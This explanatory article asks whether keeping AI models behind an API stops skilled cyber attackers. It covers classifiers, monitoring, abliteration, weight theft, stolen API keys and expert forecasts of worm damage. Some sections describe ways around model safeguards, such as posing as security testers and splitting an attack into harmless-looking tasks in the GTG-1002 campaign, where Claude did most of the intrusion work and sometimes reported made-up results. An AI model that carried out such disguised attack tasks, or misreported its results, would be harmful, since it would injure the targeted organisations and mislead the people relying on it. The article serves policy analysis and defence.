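# Does API-only access protect AI models from skilled attackers? What experts say

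## What API-only access is and whom it is meant to stop

With API-only access, the company that built an AI model keeps it on servers it controls. Customers send requests over the internet and get replies, but they never receive the model itself. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. A chat window on a company's website is equivalent, because the model also stays with the provider. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, offer their strongest models only this way.

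They hold back the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to give the model its abilities. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, run and alter, and these are called open-weight models. Examples include Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and models from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares an open-weight model to a helper you can take home, and a closed model to a helper whose company controls all your dealings with it.

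The choice between publishing a model's weights and keeping it behind an API matters more as models get better at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, given the right tools and access. Publishing the weights of such a model would make it available to everyone. Keeping it behind an API lets the company choose its users, but when Halstead and Righetti surveyed experts and forecasters for the research organisation GovAI, they found them divided over how much this helps against capable attackers (*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, 2026).

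A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to infect, disrupt or take over a machine without the owner's consent. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it require different skills. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch (an update that repairs the flaw) exists. Even after the maker finds out, attackers can keep using the flaw until the maker writes a patch and users install it.

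People can also copy, leak or sell exploits, so attackers can use ones they couldn't have built themselves. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, they appeared in WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms (programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves). Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

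### One request, from account to reply

An API provider can try to stop attackers when they open an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against fraudulent sign-ups. The provider can then tie each request to an account with a history, but it does not always know who is typing. Many accounts belong to businesses that have built their own products on the API. Anthropic lets those businesses decide whether to pass on an ID for each end user, and asks them to scramble any IDs they send. If one of a software company's thousands of users asks the model to write an exploit for a flaw in a popular mail server, the provider may be able to identify only the company.

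If an account's record leads OpenAI to assess it as higher risk, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from that account than from other customers.

The request also passes through classifiers, separate AI systems that check traffic for signs of misuse, such as an undisguised request for a mail-server exploit. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each for a different kind of harm. When a classifier flags a request, the provider can add instructions that steer the main model's reply, or stop the reply altogether. Anthropic added another option with Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026. If the classifiers flag a request as concerning cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic admits that it set these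 classifiers to be overcautious and that they catch some harmless requests. They trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

If the request gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it, because its developers trained it to decline such requests. Checking can continue while the model works. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used what it calls activation classifiers, which check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and nobody outside the company can see them.

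API access also lets the provider log how its models are used. By default, OpenAI keeps records of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but OpenAI reserves the right to end this exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. For Fable 5 and models of similar strength, Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' platforms. Its reason is that some attacks run across many requests and can't be detected by checking a single message.

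Anthropic does its slower checks on these records. It summarises individual exchanges and looks for patterns in the summaries across an account. It also compares activity with typical use, follows hacker forums, and can warn a customer or close the account. So the customer with the mail-server question might get an answer today and lose the account next week, and whether that counts as protection depends on how useful the answer was.

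The provider can also change the model for every user at once. If someone finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards, the provider can fix the weakness and replace the older version with the repaired one. It can withdraw a model entirely, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 before restoring both.

### The same request to a downloaded model

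Almost none of this applies once the user has the weights. The model runs on the user's own hardware, so the provider has no account to close and no logs to search. There are also no classifiers unless the user installs them. The model's trained tendency to refuse remains, but the user can remove it. One common method is called abliteration, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says every open-weight model has such a version. His claim is sweeping, but the number of listings suggests that attackers would seldom have to remove the refusals themselves.

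A company can move from API-only access to open weights at any time, but it cannot reverse the decision. Halstead and Righetti point out that a developer that discovers a weakness in an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but the old one stays in circulation. Open weights help defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can run and adapt a downloaded model without a provider's filter interrupting legitimate security work.

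### Two places where safeguards sit

Some of a model's safeguards, such as trained refusals, are in its weights and are copied with them. Others, such as classifiers, monitoring and account bans, depend on the provider's software and staff, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights run elsewhere.

Developers test a model's refusal training separately from the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that normally surround it, and cautions that these tests measure only one layer. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI published two days earlier, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, about one hostile request in twelve still got through. An attacker can keep trying, and refusal training cannot ban someone who has tried forty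 times, which requires a provider that monitors the account.

Anthropic's two models of June 2026 show the division most clearly, because by the company's account they are the same model with different safeguards. The public gets Fable 5, with the classifiers in place, while a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies gets Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted. This kind of arrangement is usually called vetted access. Anthropic said at launch that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Since the underlying model is the same, a thief who copied the weights behind Fable 5 would also have the weights behind Mythos 5.

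API-only access sends every request through the provider's outer safeguards and keeps the weights away from people who would run the model without them. Protecting the weights is ordinary computer security, and it can fail even if the classifiers are perfect. Partly for this reason, OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls to its stored copies of Astra. The research institute RAND has a five-level scale for how strong an attacker such protection can withstand.

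### Three kinds of attacker

How well API-only access works depends on who is attacking. Halstead and Righetti, who adapt definitions from RAND, sort attackers into five levels by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, but three groups are enough for discussing access.

| Attacker | What one operation can draw on | Examples | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | One person with limited professional expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
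| Moderately skilled hacker or criminal group | From one capable person with several weeks and $10,000 to ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million | Professional hackers working alone, well-known criminal groups, industrial spies | 10,000–100,000 individuals and 100–1,000 groups |
| State or elite team | From 100 specialists with a year and $10 million to 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | North Korea and Iran; at the top, the US, China and Russia | 10–50, plus about five at the top |

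The numbers of attackers are rough guesses from a small survey. The overall pattern is more reliable than the figures. As attackers' capability rises, their number falls from a great many to very few, and their budgets grow.

These groups would want different things from a model. A novice needs it to supply nearly all the skill. A professional hacker or a criminal gang already knows how to run an attack and might use the model to build a class of exploit they couldn't build before. The best state teams can build such exploits without AI, so they would gain mostly speed and volume. They are also the attackers with the means to try to steal the model's weights. People who ask whether API-only access stops "skilled attackers" may mean gangs or states, and the answer may differ between the two.

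Skill at hacking also differs from skill at getting past a model's filters. A novice can copy a jailbreak someone else posted, and an excellent exploit writer may not understand how classifiers behave.

Providers do not claim that API-only access stops every attack. Anthropic writes that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak (one that works across a wide range of requests). Its stated goal is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This defence will hinder someone with $1,000 and a free weekend far more than an organisation with $1 billion and several years.

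### Ways round the gate

A jailbreak is an attack on the filters themselves. An attacker who would rather not face them, or would rather face them in disguise, has at least six other options:

- Stealing the weights means copying them from the provider, by hacking or with an insider's help, and then running the model with nobody watching.
- Copying abilities through the API, or distillation, means collecting a large number of the model's outputs and training another model on them until it acquires some of the same abilities.
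- Using an open-weight model instead means downloading one that is good enough for the job and leaving the guarded model alone.
- Using stolen accounts means sending requests under an honest customer's name, with that customer's good record attached.
- Posing as a legitimate user means presenting an attack as security research, which is plausible because defenders ask many of the same questions.
- Buying the finished exploit means paying somebody more skilled for the product and never touching the model.

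Attackers who distill a model, use stolen accounts or give false identities all send traffic through the provider's systems, where the provider could at least notice something. Someone who runs stolen weights or a downloaded model sends the provider no traffic. The provider also can't see someone who buys an exploit, although the seller may have used the API to make it. Which of these routes does API-only access block, and for which attackers?

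## What surveyed experts said about API-only access

In the summer of 2025, Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, to survey cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters. They asked how much API-only access, combined with other safeguards, would reduce the risk from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. They chose worms partly because one missing skill, the ability to write a powerful enough exploit, seems to hold most attackers back. Writing the exploit is much harder than the other steps in building a worm, in many cases ten times harder or more, and the respondents broadly agreed.

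### Who took part

Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people by email. Some were experts in cybersecurity and how AI affects it. The others were superforecasters, people who have scored highly in forecasting tournaments on geopolitical questions. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first wave, in July and August 2025. Four experts and 13 superforecasters answered a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, after Anthropic had reported on cyber misuse of its models. Participants earned about $700 on average. They worked from a 16-page briefing that left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates to avoid biasing the answers.

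Only the first wave included the question about how companies should release their models, so the survey's evidence on API-only access comes from at most 21 people. Two of the eight experts completed only a shorter version of the questionnaire.

### Worm damage if anyone can download the model

Halstead and Righetti define an elite exploit as one that lets an attacker run code remotely with at least an administrator's permissions, without the user clicking or opening anything. It must also work on more than 10 million systems.

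Respondents first estimated worm damage assuming AI got no better, then estimated it again for a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift. In it, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI (the strongest models of the day) enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits within three months of full-time work. With 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers, 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain the ability if they put in the time. In a preliminary review of attacks since 2020, Halstead and Righetti found elite exploits only from states and commercial spyware firms.

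The scenario also assumes open weights and no safeguards. Its results therefore describe the harm that a gate might prevent.

| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
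| The same, with Elite Exploit Uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a worm causing $10 billion in damage roughly triples. The 12% and 5% figures are calculated from reported increases of 3.5 times and three times. Halstead and Righetti estimate that expected damage rises by a factor of two to five.

The increases deserve more trust than the dollar totals. Only two data-damaging worms since 2009 have caused $1 billion or more in damage, which implies expected damage of about $1 billion a year. The respondents' starting figures are at least ten times higher, and Halstead and Righetti call them implausible. But someone who overestimates damage by the same factor in both scenarios can still be right about the proportional increase from AI.

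Halstead and Righetti also built the risk up from parts. For each of five classes of attacker, they multiplied the chance that the class could launch a data-damaging worm by the chance that at least one member would be willing to. If the five results are p₁ to p₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅).

If two classes have chances of 10% and 20%, for example, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding them would give 30%, because addition double-counts the years in which both attack. The expected damage is the combined chance times the damage one worm would do. Respondents estimated capability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti set the damage themselves, at $1 billion to $150 billion. By this method, Elite Exploit Uplift adds roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm alone. The formula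 leaves out any help that defenders get from the same AI, so it may overstate the increase.

How much API-only access helps depends on who would do this damage, and respondents' estimates of that differed widely. They disagreed about how willing states would be to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Some said that lone hackers are numerous, less restrained than the leading states, and more likely to cause enormous damage by accident. If they are right, a provider that stops lone hackers prevents much of the added harm, but it prevents much less if most of the harm would come from gangs and states.

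### Two alternatives to open release

Halstead and Righetti asked how the risk of a $10 billion worm would change if companies did something other than publish the weights. Guarded release, to give one alternative a short name, keeps the model behind an API and trains it to refuse requests to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. The survey's description of it is unusually exact:

- Before launch, five testers working full-time for a week fail to find a universal jailbreak, but ten testers working for two months find at least one.
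- After launch, the company has a voluntary goal of leaving no new universal jailbreak unrepaired for more than two weeks. It pays up to $15,000 for reports of one. It has half a staff position for watching the internet for jailbreaks and reviewing automated alerts, plus two people on call to make repairs.
- The company protects the weights to SL2, the second of RAND's five security levels. Protection of this kind should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers, but RAND does not expect it to stop a determined state.
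- No open-weight model is meaningfully better than the best one available at the end of August 2024. The benchmark is Llama 3.1-405B, a model from Meta.

The other alternative gives defenders a head start. The public gets the guarded model, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted bug hunters get a version without the cyber restrictions. After four months, the company publishes the weights without safeguards.

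The median expert and the median superforecaster expected each alternative to reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. Respondents otherwise disagreed widely. Some expected only a small reduction, and Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which approach would work best.

### The reasons respondents gave

Respondents generally thought guarded release would do most to hinder novices and lone professional hackers, because more sophisticated attackers could get past the protections. They expected API access to help a provider spot suspicious patterns of use, but said the provider would still struggle to tell malicious users from legitimate security researchers. Many worried that sophisticated attackers would steal the weights, remove the safety measures and offer elite exploits to others as a service, a danger that API access doesn't fully address. Some thought anti-jailbreak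 measures provide only limited protection. Some also thought that requiring companies to test their models by attacking them would probably be an inefficient protection, since such tests can amount to "safety-washing".

Respondents distinguished between kinds of attackers who are all loosely called skilled. They expected safeguards to help most against attackers such as a professional hacker working alone, and less against those such as a well-known criminal gang. Elite Exploit Uplift is a scenario about lone hackers, so a policy that hinders them could reduce the risk considerably even if every gang and state gets past the safeguards. Exploits as a service could undermine that benefit, because a lone hacker who can buy from a gang doesn't need to get past the provider.

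Several respondents doubted that four months of early access would be enough for defenders, because they have to protect a lot of software and may face more vulnerabilities than they can sensibly rank. Others argued that publishing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model for as long as they liked.

Halstead and Righetti's figures on patching support the complaint about time. For widely used software, they think it plausible that 90% of patches reach users between two weeks and three months after release. If patches take three months, a defender with a four-month head start has one month to find the flaws, decide which to fix and write the patches. They also expect some of the benefit to defenders to come from new software that its makers have checked with AI before release, but they think this effect would start to show around six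 to twelve months after the tools appear, when the head start is over. A longer head start would therefore probably help more, although the survey did not test one.

### What the answers can support

The survey's guarded-release scenario differs from open release in several ways at once. The company keeps the weights secret, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, has testers attack it, and pays for reports of jailbreaks, while open-weight models stop improving. A respondent who expected the risk to halve could have attributed the drop to any of these differences, so the survey cannot show how much of it comes from API-only access itself.

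Some of this bundling is hard to avoid, because refusals do little once anyone can alter the weights. But Halstead and Righetti could have asked about a model that is available only through an API but answers every cyber request, or one with the same refusals and much better protected weights. Comparing those answers with the ones they got would have shown more about what API-only access contributes.

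The wording also explains some of the doubts. Ten testers working for two months have nearly the resources of a well-known criminal group, which can put ten professionals and several months into an operation. Respondents who said that such a group could find a jailbreak were partly repeating what the scenario had told them. The same goes for answers about theft by states, since SL2 protection was never meant to prevent it. These answers are sound judgements about the company in the scenario, but they are weaker evidence about a company with stronger defences.

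In the scenario, a lone hacker needs three months of full-time work to develop an elite exploit, while the company aims to repair each universal jailbreak within two weeks. The hacker would have to keep one jailbreak secret or find several in a row. However, the two-week target is voluntary, and the company can only repair jailbreaks it knows about.

In at least one respect, the scenario makes API-only access look better than it is likely to be in practice. Halstead and Righetti held open-weight models at their August 2024 level, which removed one of the easiest ways around API restrictions, downloading another model. The hypothetical frontier model appears about 16 months later, at the end of 2025, but elsewhere in their report they put the usual gap between the best open models and the frontier at about six months. Respondents who thought guarded release would help might have been much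 less hopeful if attackers could download a model nearly as good.

The description of monitoring, however, makes API-only access look less protective. It leaves out identity checks and account bans, and half a staff position is little monitoring compared with the logs, classifiers and account reviews that Anthropic and OpenAI now describe. Some respondents evidently assumed safeguards that the description left out, because they listed detecting suspicious patterns as an advantage of API access. It isn't clear whether the omissions or the frozen open-weight models influenced the answers more.

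A respondent might also give guarded release a low estimate either because they believe attackers will easily get round it, or because they believe it stops attackers but also keeps a useful tool from the people who find and fix vulnerabilities. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this ambiguity. They think the better policy depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and they consider that question unsettled.

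The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so one expert changing their mind could shift it noticeably. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were available and fairly easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents had no chance to discuss their estimates and revise them. No one will ever be able to check most of the answers against real outcomes, because they concern hypothetical conditions. Righetti did the work at GovAI but has since joined OpenAI, which sells API access.

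#### After Claude Mythos

The answers also predate a large change in what models can do. When Halstead and Righetti fielded the survey, the best models were good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at turning them into exploits. The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in the early 2030s and the median superforecaster around 2030. (The report's summary gives 2031 and 2029, and its later chapter 2032 and 2030.)

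In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Mythos turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. Anthropic's expert teams got these results with very large computing budgets, so they don't show what a lone hacker could do in three months.

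Halstead and Righetti do not think Mythos has met their bar, because Anthropic has not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards. No exploit Anthropic has reported meets their full definition either. The closest is a complete remote takeover of machines running the FreeBSD operating system. It needs no action by the user but affects far fewer than 10 million systems. Still, they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos would reach Elite Exploit Uplift, and they now call the respondents' forecasts conservative.

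Getting the date wrong doesn't by itself invalidate the policy answers, because respondents estimated the risk assuming the capability had arrived. But they had to imagine both the model and how a company would guard it. Anthropic has since chosen a policy that the survey did not offer, giving Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations without announcing that it would later release the weights to everyone. Respondents who objected to the head start because it ended in open release might have viewed this policy more favourably.

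### A more hopeful forecast from biology

A larger study of a different danger was more encouraging. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% with a package of countermeasures in place.

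The package would therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, about nine-tenths of the increase. In the worm survey, a policy that worked as well would lower the median expert's estimate from 41% to about 15%. Respondents who thought guarded release would have only a small effect expected a far smaller reduction.

The AI safeguards in the package resembled guarded release. Frontier models would need closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, according to the Institute's memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Major economies would also require companies that make custom DNA and other genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures brought the forecast close to its starting point, whether AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make the virus.

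That last requirement is probably the most important difference between the studies. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes how a supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of regulated pathogens and, if it finds a match, verifies that the customer has a legitimate reason to order it. Someone who has planned an attack with a stolen or jailbroken model may still have to pass these checks. Exploit writers don't depend on a comparable supplier because their product is code, which they can run or copy as soon as it works.

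However, the protection depends on its coverage, and the Institute asked experts to assume a legal duty that major economies had not yet jointly imposed. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening in the United States, with no binding enforcement, and growing political support for stronger rules. Adoption is still limited, partly because of cost. The 0.4% forecast therefore assumes much better screening than exists today.

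The attackers differ too. The biological scenario is about giving dangerous abilities to people without expertise. Elite Exploit Uplift starts with professional hackers, some of whom may already know how to disguise a request or find a stolen account. Both groups of respondents could believe that safeguards work best against people with little skill and still reach different conclusions, because they were thinking about different attackers.

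Closing a model may also do more harm in cybersecurity than in biology, because refusals that block attackers can keep software companies from fixing flaws in their own products. Letting more people make influenza virus seems less likely to help a public-health agency prevent an epidemic.

The respondents' backgrounds may also matter. The Institute recruited its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They were well placed to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but perhaps less so to judge whether a company can prevent jailbreaks or keep its weights secret. The worm survey's experts came from cybersecurity, where people regularly see defences fail. That could make them better judges of an API's weaknesses, or just more pessimistic. The worm survey had eight experts and the Institute's had 46, so some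 of the difference between their results may also be due to chance.

The biology study had a larger sample, but most of its participants still underestimated AI. They expected that no model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The Institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The estimate for the countermeasures doesn't depend directly on that date, but it does depend on how the experts pictured the models the countermeasures would have to contain.

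The biology experts' 0.4% forecast is for closed models and DNA screening together. Even if it is right, the screening could account for most of the effect and the closed weights for very little.

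## The view that API-only access protects because providers can watch and act

Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected API access to help because a provider can spot suspicious patterns of use. People who make this argument can accept that skilled attackers will get some harmful requests answered, because those attackers still have to do their work through the provider's systems, where the provider can notice it, stop it and warn the victims.

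A serious attack usually takes many requests, and the provider could catch any of them. If a provider's checks flag only one malicious request in a thousand, and each request carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one flag in n requests is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 63% after 1,000 requests and more than 99% after 5,000. The lone hacker in the survey's scenario could easily send that many in three months. In practice, a disguise that gets past a classifier once will probably get past it again, so the real chance rises more slowly.

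The provider may also see an attack earlier, and see more of it, than anyone except the attackers. A company under attack sees only its own break-in, while the provider may see the attacker preparing thirty. Anthropic makes a similar point about propaganda in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A social media site usually discovers a campaign once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see people choosing targets and drafting the material. Anthropic shut down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience.

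Once a provider notices misuse, it can ban the users responsible, fix the safeguard they got past, and give evidence to victims and police.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) set out the idea before ChatGPT existed. The developer lets people use an AI system at arm's length instead of distributing it openly. The developer has to restrict what they do with it and prevent them from modifying it to escape the restrictions. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane offered this as a way forward for labs facing dilemmas over how to share their models. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute stresses that the company needs an effective way to track how people use its model.

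### From a single request to a human investigator

Besides running classifiers and reviewing accounts, providers look for links between accounts and have human investigators follow up the most worrying cases.

Automatic filters work best when the harm is visible in the request. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes severe and lasting pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The block also prompted Anthropic's staff to investigate who was asking.

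The same filters can miss harm that isn't visible in the conversation. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users on a network of dating apps in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the studio made money from it was visible in any single exchange.

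OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a focus on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Over time, users sometimes reveal what they are doing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running fake online personas who had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed their own security precautions. Russian propagandists made a similar mistake in a campaign OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026, using ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. The disinformation researcher Darren Linvill said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get them caught. The reports were not entirely reliable evidence, because the Russians also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

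An account used for only one session leaves a provider almost no history to review. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware writers who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single session to make small improvements to their code. OpenAI still found the accounts, but a provider has to connect such accounts to each other before it can see a pattern.

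A provider can link accounts to the same attacker through shared computers, payment details or contact information, sometimes with outside help. OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with security companies' reports on Chinese hackers. OpenAI says that in at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

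A provider that follows links may find only a middleman. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay, which passed on tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. One of those customers drafted an entire grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour.

Human investigators can combine these clues with evidence from outside the platform. Anthropic discovered that two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. But investigators also depend on tips from outsiders. The All Eyes on Wagner project alerted Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that was using Claude every day to produce material for a radio station.

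This work leads to regular bans. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024. Nobody knows how many attackers there are, so we can't tell from these numbers what share of them the companies catch.

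### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known test of a provider's monitoring is a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

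The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They divided the attacks into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the hands-on work. At peak activity, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. The humans stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per attack.

Neither Claude's training to refuse such work nor the checks on individual requests stopped the campaign. Its sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the campaign extended. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities.

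By then, the group had broken into a handful of its targets. It had used Claude to collect passwords, create back doors, and extract private data and sort it by intelligence value. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams. Banning the group's accounts could not close the back doors, so the warnings to victims may have mattered more.

Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the company took to detect it. But the attackers worked fast. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and start exploring the victim's internal systems. In another, it extracted and analysed a database in two to six hours. A ten-day investigation is slow by comparison, even if the first bans came early in it.

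Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a few of the 30 or so targets, though it does not claim that its intervention protected the rest. Claude's made-up results, including passwords that didn't work, had also hindered the attackers. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Supporters of API-only access see the campaign as a partial success for their approach. A state-backed group got past the first safeguards and stole data, but it lost its accounts and its victims learned what had happened. If the group had used a downloaded model, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

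### More attacks of the same kind

GTG-1002's methods spread quickly. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, a political activist and other suspected state groups using Claude to run large parts of their attacks. Some used publicly available software that organises a model's work in much the same way, so they didn't have to build their own.

| Attackers | What they did before Anthropic stopped them |
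|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Targeted more than 20 organisations and took email records from at least eight |
| Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Took over a terabyte from one technology company, and data belonging to thousands of another supplier's customers |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
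| French-speaking activist working alone | Targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 |

Monitoring came too late for many of these victims. In one of the ShinyHunters break-ins, the attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud system in about three hours. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, and says they aren't typical misuse. They are unlikely to include an attacker if a classifier blocked the first request, so the table is weak evidence of how often monitoring fails.

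The Chinese-speaking group comes closest to the danger described in Halstead and Righetti's survey. It had Claude search around the clock for flaws in security products and network equipment, write exploits, and test them in a laboratory. Anthropic does not say that any of the results would count as an elite exploit, but the group keeps every exploit it finished before the ban.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have stricter cyber safeguards than the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models these attackers used. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of the period the findings cover, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

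In October 2026, OpenAI announced that, besides the Russian accounts, it had banned Iranian ones that had used ChatGPT to edit articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and offer them to news outlets under false names. By then, the operation had been placing articles for about 15 months. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that nearly 100 were published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Offering articles to small outlets takes far fewer requests than attacking 30 organisations at once, which may be one reason the operation lasted.

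### Hiding behind other people's accounts

A ban deters attackers much less when they are using someone else's account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. The activist rotated the keys so that the malicious requests mixed with the real owners' requests. The ShinyHunters criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In such cases, the victim pays for the computing.

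Attackers can buy access that others have stolen. Researchers at Google's Threat Intelligence Group found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks the account, which suggests that bans are common enough to worry buyers, but also that sellers can replace accounts cheaply. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says that theft of AI access has grown considerably in 2026.

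The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for AI services, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings, so the total is a better measure of interest in free access than of attacks.

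One visitor sent the decoy complete instructions for an automated hacking agent, which was to find targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Markovic notes that working through a hijacked service keeps the operators anonymous and lets them avoid the provider's bans. Some of the services they were looking for belong to companies that run a model on their own servers, which no outside provider monitors.

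Supporters of monitoring can answer that requests from a stolen account still pass through the provider's classifiers, even though the theft hides who sent them. A sudden change in the account's behaviour can also signal a problem. Once the provider notices the theft, it can disable the key and tell the owner. Anthropic identified both the activist and the ShinyHunters criminals, though only after weeks of attacks using stolen keys.

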